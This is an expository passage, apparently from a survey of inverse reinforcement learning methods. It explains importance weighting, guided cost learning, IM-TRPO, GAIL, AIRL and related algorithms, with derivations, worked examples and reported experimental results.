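Dividing by the average weight cancels any constant factor in $p$. In IRL, this avoids computing the normalizing constant, which is a sum over all possible trajectories.

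Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to learn rewards without a transition table. Their method starts from a baseline policy, for example one that chooses actions uniformly at random. It looks for the distribution over trajectories that stays as close as possible to the baseline's (measured by relative entropy, also called KL divergence) while matching the expert's total of each feature to within a tolerance $\epsilon_i$. The solution is

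$$P_\theta(\tau)=\frac1{Z(\theta)}\,D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

Here $f(\tau)$ holds the discounted feature totals of the trajectory, $U(\tau)$ is the product of the baseline's action probabilities, and $D(\tau)$ is the product of the start and transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. A trajectory sampled with some policy $\pi$ has probability $D(\tau)\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of that policy's action probabilities. The weight is therefore

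$$w(\tau)=\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)}=\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

The unknown factor $D(\tau)$ cancels because the sampling and target distributions share the same environment. The remaining expression depends only on the two policies, which the learner chose, and the features it recorded. The gradient for each feature's weight is the expert's total for that feature minus the weighted average of the samples' totals, with a correction of size $\epsilon_i$ that pulls the feature's weight towards zero. If the expert and the baseline differ on a feature by less than the tolerance $\epsilon_i$, its weight stays at exactly zero. One batch of trajectories can serve every value of $\theta$, because only the weights on the samples change.

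The cancellation biases the estimate in random environments. In the two-state problem, an agent that chooses evenly makes 0, 1 or 2 arrivals with probabilities 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24. With the same policy as baseline and sampler, the weights are $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$. The weighted average reaches the expert's 1.2 at $\theta=0.54$, whereas maximum causal entropy gives 0.86, and extra rollouts would not remove the difference. As in the 2008 maximum entropy approximation, the weights favour lucky runs as well as good choices, so a first move succeeds 88% of the time under the target distribution instead of the true 80%. Luck then accounts for some of the expert's arrivals, and the estimated preference is weaker. An agent that follows the soft policy for $\theta=0.54$ averages only 1.09 arrivals.

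The flaw disappears in deterministic environments, so Gleave and Toyer assume determinism when they derive methods of this type. Weighting each trajectory by $\pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$ also avoids the flaw, and the transition terms cancel here too. But this weight depends on the action probabilities of $\pi_\theta$, and computing them requires the planner that reweighting was meant to replace.

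Boularias and colleagues nevertheless tested their method on problems with random transitions. On a 50 by 50 grid where 30% of moves fail, it learned a reward similar to the true one from 10 demonstrations and 10 trajectories of a uniformly random policy. Maximum entropy IRL with a transition table estimated from sampled trajectories failed to find the reward at the goal because the table was inaccurate. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods did nearly as well as the expert, but there the table-based method received a list of possible next states and had to estimate only how often actions succeed.

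Boularias and colleagues scored each learned reward by computing its optimal policy from the true transition probabilities. This kept errors in policy search from affecting the score, but it also hid some of the damage from reweighting, since scaling a reward down doesn't change its optimal policy. The samples therefore replaced the planner only during reward learning.

The last test, the game ball-in-a-cup, had no exact planner. The player swings a ball that hangs from a cup by a string and tries to catch it in the cup. The method received 10 recorded human movements and 290 features. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time across three runs. Searching all possible movements was infeasible, so the policy search that used this reward started from slightly altered copies of seven other human recordings.

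### When the weights degenerate

Reweighting works only if the sampler often produces trajectories that are likely under the target. Otherwise a few samples carry nearly all the weight. A standard diagnostic is the effective sample size, which *ProxPI* (2026), a paper on sampling-based control, gives as

$$\widehat{\text{ESS}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of rollouts when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single rollout has all the weight. In the two-state problem, reweighting 100 rollouts from the even policy to $\theta=0.54$ gives an effective sample size of about 85.

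The loss compounds with the length of the task because the weights multiply. If the agent faced the two-state problem 20 times in a row, 100 rollouts would be equivalent to fewer than four from the target. With 50 repetitions, or 100 decisions, the learner would need about 4,000 rollouts to match one from the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that accurate estimation needs roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the relative entropy of the target with respect to the sampler. For 50 repetitions that is only about 76, since the effective sample size is more sensitive to rare trajectories with very large weights. By either measure, doubling the length of the task squares the number of rollouts required.

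Small changes to a policy can have the same effect. *TeamTR* (2026) studies teams of language models that take turns being fine-tuned on competition mathematics. After one of three models had changed, rollouts from before the change kept 42% of their effective sample size. After two had changed, they kept 18%, and one rollout's weight reached 312. The paper's method therefore collects new rollouts after each model update.

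### Guided cost learning: a sampler that follows the reward

The best sampler for estimating the normaliser is the target distribution itself, which changes with every update of the reward. Guided cost learning, the method of Finn and colleagues, moves the sampler along with it. They write the problem in terms of a cost $c_\theta=-r_\theta$, represented by a neural network, and minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{demos}}c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log\frac1M\sum_{j\in\text{samples}}\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

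The first sum lowers the cost of the demonstrations. The logarithm estimates the normaliser, and its gradient raises the cost of each sample in proportion to the weight $w_j=e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}/q(\tau_j)$. With deterministic dynamics, every observed transition has probability 1, so from a fixed start the density $q(\tau)$ is the product of the controller's action probabilities.

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

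1. Run the current controller a few times on the robot or in the simulator.
2. Add the new trajectories to those from all earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost network, using the demonstrations and the weighted samples.
4. Fit a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the new trajectories, and use it to improve the controller under the current cost, within a limit on how far the controller may change.

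The controller does not have to be optimal for the current cost, because the weights correct for the difference. The samples come from many controllers, so the algorithm divides by the average of their densities.

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) notes that the estimate can still have very high variance if the sampler misses some low-cost trajectories. When no sample lies near the demonstrations, the learner can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without a compensating rise in the estimated normaliser. Finn and colleagues found that the objective often became unbounded with small batches, so they added the demonstrations to the samples and estimated the demonstrations' density by fitting a Gaussian to them.

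The weights were necessary in a test with a simulated point mass and 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. Without them, the method reproduced the average movement but greatly overestimated its variability. With the weights but no entropy bonus in the controller's objective, it produced no variability.

The most informative comparison used a two-armed PR2 robot, which learned directly from five-second physical rollouts. People guided its arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. Relative entropy IRL and guided cost learning used the same kind of neural network cost and started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations, but only guided cost learning then adapted its sampler.

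| Task and measure | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy learned with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack, successful attempts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds, share that reached the cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

On the dish task, guided cost learning used 90 rollouts, or about seven and a half minutes of movement, and relative entropy IRL used 100. In simulated tests, more samples generally did not help the fixed-sampler methods, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

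In the pouring task, these few samples were enough to train a good policy alongside the cost, but a new policy trained afterwards on the finished cost did not pour well. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex motions, the learned cost tends to be valid only near the trajectories the sampler visited. In such cases they recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost, which is little use to someone who wants to know the expert's reward.

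More recent work, such as *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still builds on guided cost learning and estimates the normaliser by importance sampling.

### Running the current policy and improving it

Reweighting is unnecessary if the samples come from the policy that the learner wants to evaluate. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, keep one policy, compare its rollouts with the expert's, and improve it by policy gradient. They also give up the goal of recovering a reward. Their objective is the expert's largest possible lead over the learner under any cost in a chosen class $\mathcal C$:

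$$\delta(\pi)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \big(\text{expected cost of }\pi-\text{expected cost of the expert}\big).$$

If the costs are weighted sums of features, $c=w\cdot\phi$ with $\|w\|_2\le1$, the maximum has a closed form. A vector's inner product with a unit vector is largest when the two point in the same direction, so

$$\hat w=\frac{\hat\mu(\pi)-\hat\mu_E}{\|\hat\mu(\pi)-\hat\mu_E\|_2},\qquad \hat\delta(\pi)=\|\hat\mu(\pi)-\hat\mu_E\|_2.$$

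Features that the learner accumulates more of than the expert become costly. The weights use the direction from the first round of Abbeel and Ng's loop, with the sign reversed because they define a cost rather than a reward. The objective is the remaining distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectation vectors.

The simpler of their two algorithms, IM-REINFORCE, takes expert trajectories and initial policy parameters $\omega$, and repeats four lines:

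1. *Roll out trajectories from the current policy.* This is the only line that uses the environment.
2. *Compute the cost.* Average the discounted features over the rollouts, subtract the expert's averages, and divide by the length of the difference to get $\hat w$.
3. *Estimate the policy gradient.* For each action in the rollouts, add up the discounted costs $\hat w\cdot\phi$ from that point to the end of the trajectory. Multiply this total by $\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t|s_t)$ and average, weighting later actions less by $\gamma^t$.
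4. *Take a small step* that lowers the expected cost, and return to line 1.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves the whole decision problem for $\hat w$ before choosing new weights. IM-REINFORCE has no such inner loop. It takes one policy gradient step and then recomputes the cost, which can change after every step because it depends on the current policy.

In the two-state problem, the single weight can only be $-1$ or $+1$. A learner that averages 0.88 arrivals sets it to $-1$, which makes arrivals desirable. If the learner overshoots to 1.25, the weight flips to $+1$ and arrivals become costly. The weight therefore shows which way the learner should adjust but, unlike $\theta=0.86$, never converges to a description of what the expert wants. Sampling error can also give the weight the wrong sign when the learner is close to the expert. With 100 rollouts, this would happen about a quarter of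 the time for a learner averaging 1.25 arrivals.

The estimated policy gradient is very noisy, which forces IM-REINFORCE to take tiny steps. IM-TRPO borrows a remedy from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy may move in each round. It has only two lines:

1. *Roll out trajectories from the current policy* $\pi_0$.
2. *Find the policy that minimises the predicted distance to the expert*, among those whose action probabilities stay close to $\pi_0$'s. The measure of closeness is the relative entropy between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the visited states, which may not exceed a limit $\Delta$.

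The prediction in the second line uses the same rollouts. For each visited state and action, let $\hat\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted features that $\pi_0$ collected from that point on. The predicted change in feature expectations under a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat\psi(\pi)=\hat{\mathbb E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}-1\Big)\,\hat\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The term $\hat\psi(\pi)$ adds the features of actions that $\pi$ chooses more often than $\pi_0$ and subtracts the features of those it chooses less often. The worst-case cost now points along $\hat\mu(\pi_0)-\hat\mu_E+\hat\psi(\pi)$, and we minimise the length of that vector. The cost changes with every candidate policy, but recomputing it takes only arithmetic on the stored rollouts.

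If an agent in the two-state problem chooses each action equally often, accurate rollouts would show that the better action yields 0.96 more arrivals on average at the first decision and 0.8 more at the second. If the new policy takes the better action with probability $p$ at both decisions, the predicted average is $1.76p$, which equals the expert's 1.2 at $p \approx 0.68$. Other policies match the expert's average equally well, and without an entropy bonus nothing in the algorithm favors the most random of them.

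The formula weights each action by a single importance ratio, so the ratios do not multiply over the whole trajectory. It ignores that the new policy will visit different states, but the trust region keeps this error small. A version that penalises the largest policy change in any state is proven never to make the objective worse in any round. IM-TRPO cannot compute that maximum from samples, so it uses the average change, which had worked well in earlier experiments with TRPO.

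### How well the learned policies imitate

Because both algorithms search by small steps, they can stop at a policy that is only locally best. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing IM-REINFORCE on 64 by 64 grids with LPAL, the linear program that uses the transition table to find a global optimum. IM-REINFORCE reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL's policies and needed similar amounts of expert data. On a larger grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes, while LPAL averaged 10 minutes and its times varied widely.

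However, this comparison used no rollouts. Ho and colleagues computed the Q-values in the policy gradient by value iteration, so IM-REINFORCE also had the full transition table. The result is good evidence that local search finds good policies on such grids, but it does not measure the noise that sampling would add.

The continuous tasks did use sampling. On Levine and Koltun's two-dimensional plane, IM-TRPO matched the expert's true cost whether the demonstrations were globally or only locally optimal. It performed as well as trajectories planned with the cost from CIOC, a method that uses derivatives of the dynamics.

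In a third environment, Waterworld, an agent catches or avoids moving targets according to their colour. Ho and colleagues varied the number of sensors, which gave the policy 27, 52 or 102 inputs. With 25 expert trajectories and 50 rollouts in each of 100 rounds, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly at every size, while IM-REINFORCE did much worse. Both algorithms had the same number of rollouts, so the difference reflects how well they used them. Choosing the cost function added no measurable time to a round.

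An ICML reviewer called the Waterworld result "basically a proof of concept with no baseline". The reviewer had found no other publication that used the environment and suspected it might be nearly trivial. The concern about difficulty is fair, since the experiment compared only the two new algorithms.

The hardest test used Levine and Koltun's highway task and the same human demonstrations, but restricted the policy's view of the road. CIOC was given the position and speed of every car and a full model of the dynamics. IM-TRPO's policy received 610 numbers covering the last five time steps: simulated distance readings to the road edges and nearby cars, plus the speed and rate of turn of the car it was driving.

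| Measure and driving style | Human | CIOC | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average speed (km/h)** | | | |
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| Evasive | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Tailgating | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| **Time close behind others (s)** | | | |
| Aggressive | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Evasive | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Tailgating | 99.5 | 111.0 | 71.4 |
| **Time close in front of others (s)** | | | |
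| Aggressive | 16.7 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Evasive | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Tailgating | 7.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

CIOC was closer to the human on six of the nine measures, though Ho and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable and the three styles are recognisable in IM-TRPO's driving. Compared with the human, IM-TRPO's evasive driver was 39 km/h slower and its tailgater spent 28 fewer seconds close behind other cars. IM-TRPO did better than CIOC on the evasive driver's time behind others. Because IM-TRPO lacked both the dynamics model and the full view of the road, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

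The highway policies also needed a lot of simulation. Each style took 10 million steps, in 500 rounds of 20,000. At the PR2's rate of 20 actions per second, that would take almost six days of continuous movement. Guided cost learning placed the dish after about 9,000 steps, but its simple controller handled only one target position at a time, while the highway policy was a neural network that had to respond to changing traffic.

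### Shorter samples for long tasks

Rollouts become less efficient as the discount factor approaches 1, because each one provides only a single noisy total from a long run. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, keep the closed-form choice of weights but estimate the learner's feature expectations from single transitions. A neural network learns the successor features of each state and action, which are the discounted features the policy will accumulate from that point. It learns them much as Q-learning learns values, by comparing its prediction at one step with the observed features plus its discounted prediction at the next step.

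Let $v(s)$ be the successor features of a state, averaged over the policy's actions. Then

$$\mu(\pi)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,s')}\big[v(s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where the pairs $(s,s')$ can be transitions recorded under any policy, provided that states count in proportion to its discounted visits. The identity follows from LPAL's visit-counting equations: subtracting the arrivals from the visits leaves only the starts, and the average of $v$ over start states is $\mu(\pi)$. Old transitions therefore remain useful after the policy has changed, without the trajectory weights that degenerate.

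On ten simulated control tasks, Jain and colleagues gave their method one expert demonstration, without the expert's actions, and a million steps in the environment. It scored 16% higher on average than the competing methods, including two that also saw the actions. It performed almost as well with a weaker policy optimiser, whereas methods that learn a discriminator to tell the expert from the learner did noticeably worse with one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains a problem, because a policy that never reaches the expert's part of the state space collects no transitions there. They suggest restarting the environment from chosen states, which requires reset access.

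## Updating the reward and policy in alternation

IM-TRPO took 10 million simulated steps to learn each driving style. Abbeel and Ng's driving test went through 30 candidate rewards per style, so training a policy from scratch for each reward, at 10 million steps each, would take 300 million steps per style. Most of this training would be wasted. The early rewards are wrong, so finding the best policy for each is of little use. Later rewards change only slightly from round to round, so the previous round's policy is already nearly right.

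Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the nested loop as dual ascent. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers, and the learner solves the whole policy problem again after every reward update. This works well when the learner can solve the problem by sweeping a small table, but if it has only rollouts, each update requires a complete run of reinforcement learning.

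The alternative is to keep one policy and one reward and improve each a little in turn. Guided cost learning and IM-TRPO already do this, but guided cost learning depends on importance weights that can degenerate, and IM-TRPO allows only costs that are linear in given features. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids both problems.

### GAIL: a classifier supplies the reward

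If every state-action pair has its own feature, matching the expert's feature expectations means matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly, $d^\pi(s,a)=d^E(s,a)$ for every pair. This is a bad goal with a finite set of recordings, because most pairs in a large environment never appear in them, and exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting those pairs.

Ho and Ermon replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimise

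$$\max_c\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\big(d^\pi(s,a)-d^E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big\}-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $c$ is a cost function, $\psi$ is a charge for using that cost function, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. The maximum over $c$ is the expert's largest lead over the learner, after subtracting the charge. If $\psi$ is zero for short weighted sums of features and infinite for everything else, the maximum is the distance between feature expectations that IM-TRPO minimises.

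GAIL's charge permits any cost function that is negative everywhere. It equals the expert's average of $-c-\log(1-e^c)$, which is lowest at $c=-\log2$. The charge rises slowly as the costs of the expert's pairs fall below that value, and grows without limit as they approach zero. Substituting it cancels the two terms in $d^E c$ and leaves

$$\max_c\ \mathbb E_{d^\pi}[c]+\mathbb E_{d^E}[\log(1-e^{c})]=\max_D\ \mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{d^E}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

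with $D=e^c$, a number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of a classifier that receives a state-action pair and outputs the probability $D$ that it came from the learner instead of the expert. Generative adversarial networks use the same objective to train a network that produces images against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to tell them from real ones.

For each pair, the best output is $D=d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^E)$. Putting this back into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. The learner never has to compute either occupancy measure, because both expectations are averages over samples. Each round of GAIL has three steps:

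1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at separating these pairs from the expert's.
3. Take a TRPO step on the policy with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward, plus the entropy bonus if $\lambda>0$.

In the two-state problem, let the expert follow the soft policy for $\theta=0.86$ and let the learner choose every action with equal probability. A perfectly trained discriminator would supply these rewards:

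| State and action | Expert's visits per run | Learner's visits per run | $D$ | Reward, $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| L, move | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| R, stay | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, move | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Moving out of L and staying in R earn the most reward, so the policy step makes both more likely. This changes the learner's visits, which in turn changes the rewards.

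Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 in every row and every reward is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Training a new policy on this constant reward would not favor any action over another. Using a discriminator saved earlier in training does not help much, because its output depends on $d^\pi$ and reflects only how one particular policy differed from the expert. GAIL therefore produces a policy but not a reusable reward.

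When episodes can end early, a constant positive reward affects behaviour, because the agent earns more by keeping the episode going. Gleave and Toyer cite an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed reward for each step before it fell was enough to produce behaviour that looked competent. GAIL's reward is always positive, so a good score on such tasks may be partly due to the termination rule.

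Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained with TRPO on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. It matched the expert on a humanoid robot with a high-dimensional state. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, never passed 60% of the expert's performance there. The methods with linear costs did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm.

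GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. Imitation therefore took roughly one run of reinforcement learning, instead of one run per candidate reward. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that the method is still not particularly efficient in its use of interaction.

### AIRL: keeping a reward inside the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives convergence. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), the discriminator outputs the probability that a pair came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's convention, and has the form

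$$D'(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The learner knows its own action probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ and fills them in, so training adjusts only $f$. The policy's reward is

$$\log D'(s,a)-\log(1-D'(s,a))=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s),$$

which is $f$ plus the entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert, $D'$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires $e^{f}=\pi_E(a|s)$. The discriminator's output is flat, while $f$ holds the logarithm of the expert's policy.

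This $f$ is Rawat and Rust's copy of the policy, and it fails when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues give an example in which an agent at S can choose action $a$, which leads to A, or action $b$, which leads to B. The agent receives a reward of 1 for returning to S from A and −1 for returning from B. A reward function that instead gives 1 for choosing $a$ and −1 for choosing $b$ produces the same behaviour. If the two destinations are swapped, the original reward function makes the agent switch to $b$, but the substitute makes it keep choosing $a$, which now leads to B.

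To separate the goal from the route, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward $g$ that depends only on the state and a shaping term $h$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Suppose the true reward $r(s)$ also depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome. The logarithm of the expert's policy is then $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V$ is the expert's soft value. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

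$$g(s)-h(s)-r(s)+V(s)=\gamma\big(V(s')-h(s')\big).$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so $V-h$ must be the same at every state that some action reaches from $s$. If chains of shared predecessors connect all the states, $V-h$ is constant everywhere, so $g$ equals $r$ plus a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the transitions decomposability.

Gleave and Toyer point out that a grid without a "stay" action is not decomposable. If the cells are coloured like a checkerboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every white cell therefore doesn't change the best behaviour, and no demonstration could reveal the addition. With a "stay" action, the agent could remain on a white cell and keep collecting the extra reward. Fu and colleagues write that all of their test environments are decomposable, but Gleave and Toyer could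 not determine whether the standard benchmarks are.

### Testing the reward in a changed environment

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where soft value iteration could find the policies. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward depended only on the state. When the learned reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward. After the transition probabilities changed, the policy for this shaped reward did only slightly better than random actions.

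The next two tasks were continuous. In a maze, the passage was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other, the learner trained on a normal ant and was tested on one with two legs shrunk and disabled. For each test, the learner kept its reward fixed and used it to train a new policy in the changed environment. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

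| Method | Maze with moved passage | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL's predecessor on whole trajectories, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, reused unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, training with it reached 41% of the score achieved with the true reward, enough for the ant to turn around and crawl forwards on its hind legs. The fairest comparison is with the state-action version of AIRL, because GAIL's policy received no further training in the changed environment. Reusing a reward this way requires rollouts in both the old and new environments.

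When training and test conditions were the same, the extra structure brought no advantage. AIRL with a state-action reward scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and 1,239 on the ant, while GAIL scored 1,643 and 1,359. The state-only version scored only 892 on HalfCheetah. A reward that depends only on states cannot directly penalize actions, so it is better suited to transfer than to close imitation.

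The reward also tends to lose information during training. Fu and colleagues observe that it can "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies, which makes the final version hard to optimise from scratch. As a partial remedy, they train the discriminator on samples from the last 20 rounds instead of only the latest. The same problem may explain why a new policy trained on the final cost from guided cost learning poured so few almonds.

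### When the same action can have different outcomes

AIRL's shaping term depends on the next state that actually occurred, so in a random environment it can be impossible to represent the correct answer. In the two-state problem, an agent in L that ends the step in L may have chosen to stay, or may have tried to move and failed. At the second decision, the logarithm of the expert's policy is $-1.10$ for staying and $-0.41$ for moving, but $g(L)+\gamma h(L)-h(L)$ is a single number and cannot equal both. More generally, Gleave and Toyer point out that in such cases there may be no function of $s$ and $s'$ that fits, however long the training.

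Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the observed next state with an average over possible next states:

$$f(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}[h(s')]-h(s).$$

For "move" the average is $0.8\,h(R)+0.2\,h(L)$, and for "stay" it is $h(L)$, so the two actions no longer share a value. The learner does not know $P$, so it trains a model $\hat P$ on the transitions it collects and updates it every round. It also uses $\hat P$ to generate short artificial rollouts, so it needs fewer real ones. This reward depends on the action, unlike the reward in AIRL's state-only version, so AIRL's argument for transfer does not apply.

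Zhan and colleagues prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in the model changes the reward by at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}|S|\,\epsilon R_{\max}$. This bound shrinks to zero as the model error does, but it is very loose. With two states, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it is almost $2R_{\max}$, the largest possible difference between two rewards that lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The robots in their experiments have continuous state spaces, so $|S|$ is infinite and the bound gives no finite limit on the error.

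In those experiments, Gaussian noise made the robots' movements random. The comparison included discriminator actor-critic (DAC), an adversarial method that reuses old transitions. GAIL and AIRL received ten times as many environment steps as the other two methods on the running and hopping robots. The table gives each method's best score.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
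|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random, 10 demonstrations** | | | | | |
| Hopper | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker2d | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| **Deterministic, 1,000 demonstrations** | | | | | |
| Double pendulum | 9,357 | 9,324 | 355 | 9,360 | 9,360 |
| HalfCheetah | 13,499 | 3,503 | 3,238 | 10,102 | 6,510 |

The new method performed best on all three random tasks with few demonstrations. On two Atari games, it also beat a version of AIRL adapted to images. On BattleZone, it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for the adapted AIRL and 22,300 for the expert. These scores do not measure the effect of the corrected shaping term alone, because the method also benefits from the artificial rollouts. Zhan and colleagues report that both parts helped in separate tests, and that the rollouts were crucial for reducing interaction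 with the real environment. DAC did much better than their method on the deterministic HalfCheetah, which they attribute to errors in the learned model.

### One policy step for each reward step, with a guarantee

Neither GAIL nor AIRL comes with a proof that its alternating updates converge. Gleave and Toyer show that AIRL's discriminator follows the maximum entropy gradient if $f$ is already the soft advantage (the soft Q-value minus the soft value) for some reward, but nothing ensures that this condition holds during training.

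In 2022, Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave a method with such a proof. It has no discriminator and goes back to the likelihood gradient. Each round does the following:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that chooses actions in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. This is one step of soft policy iteration, and it usually does not reach the best policy for the reward.
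3. Sample one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Move $\theta$ a small distance along the difference between their discounted sums of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$.

The gradient in step 4 is biased, because its second trajectory should come from the best policy for the current reward. The proof keeps this bias small by making the policy improve faster than the reward moves. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap in round $k$ between the current policy's soft Q-function and the optimal one. A policy step shrinks the gap by the factor $\gamma$, and a reward step adds to it in proportion to its length:

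$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L_q\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L_q$ bounds how quickly the optimal Q-function changes with $\theta$. If no reward step is longer than $\delta$, the gap eventually falls to about $2L_q\delta/(1-\gamma)$ or less. At $\gamma=0.99$ the policy can lag by a hundred times the amount that one reward step adds, so long tasks call for very small reward steps.

If the method runs for $K$ rounds with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. When the reward is linear in features, the likelihood has a single peak and the method approaches the maximum causal entropy solution. When the reward is a neural network, the method is only proven to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may not give the best reward.

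The proof makes three demanding assumptions. First, under every policy, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and its starting state must quickly stop affecting the probabilities of its later states. This excludes a robot that falls and can never get up. Second, the reward's gradient must be bounded and change smoothly with $\theta$. Multilayer networks do not meet this condition without limits on their weights. Third, step 1 must be exact. In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns the soft Q-function from sampled transitions.

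They tested the method on five simulated robots, using one expert trajectory for each. On Walker2d it scored 4,505 with a state-action reward, compared with 1,113 for GAIL and 5,344 for the expert. Its lead over f-IRL was much smaller, between 1% and 9% when the better of the new method's two versions is counted for each robot. f-IRL is also non-adversarial and alternates single steps, but it has no convergence proof.

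The state-only version also did best on Fu and colleagues' disabled ant. A policy trained on its transferred reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for AIRL and 320 for the true reward. The AIRL figure is identical to the one Fu and colleagues reported, so it probably comes from their paper and not from a new run with the same policy optimiser.

### Instability and the replies to it

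The most common objection to adversarial methods is that their training is unreliable. In Zhan and colleagues' deterministic tests, AIRL scored 355 on the double pendulum, while GAIL came close to the expert's 9,357 with the same policy optimiser and number of demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their imitation results because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. Fu and colleagues had found AIRL about as good as GAIL, so its performance evidently depends a great deal on the task and the implementation.

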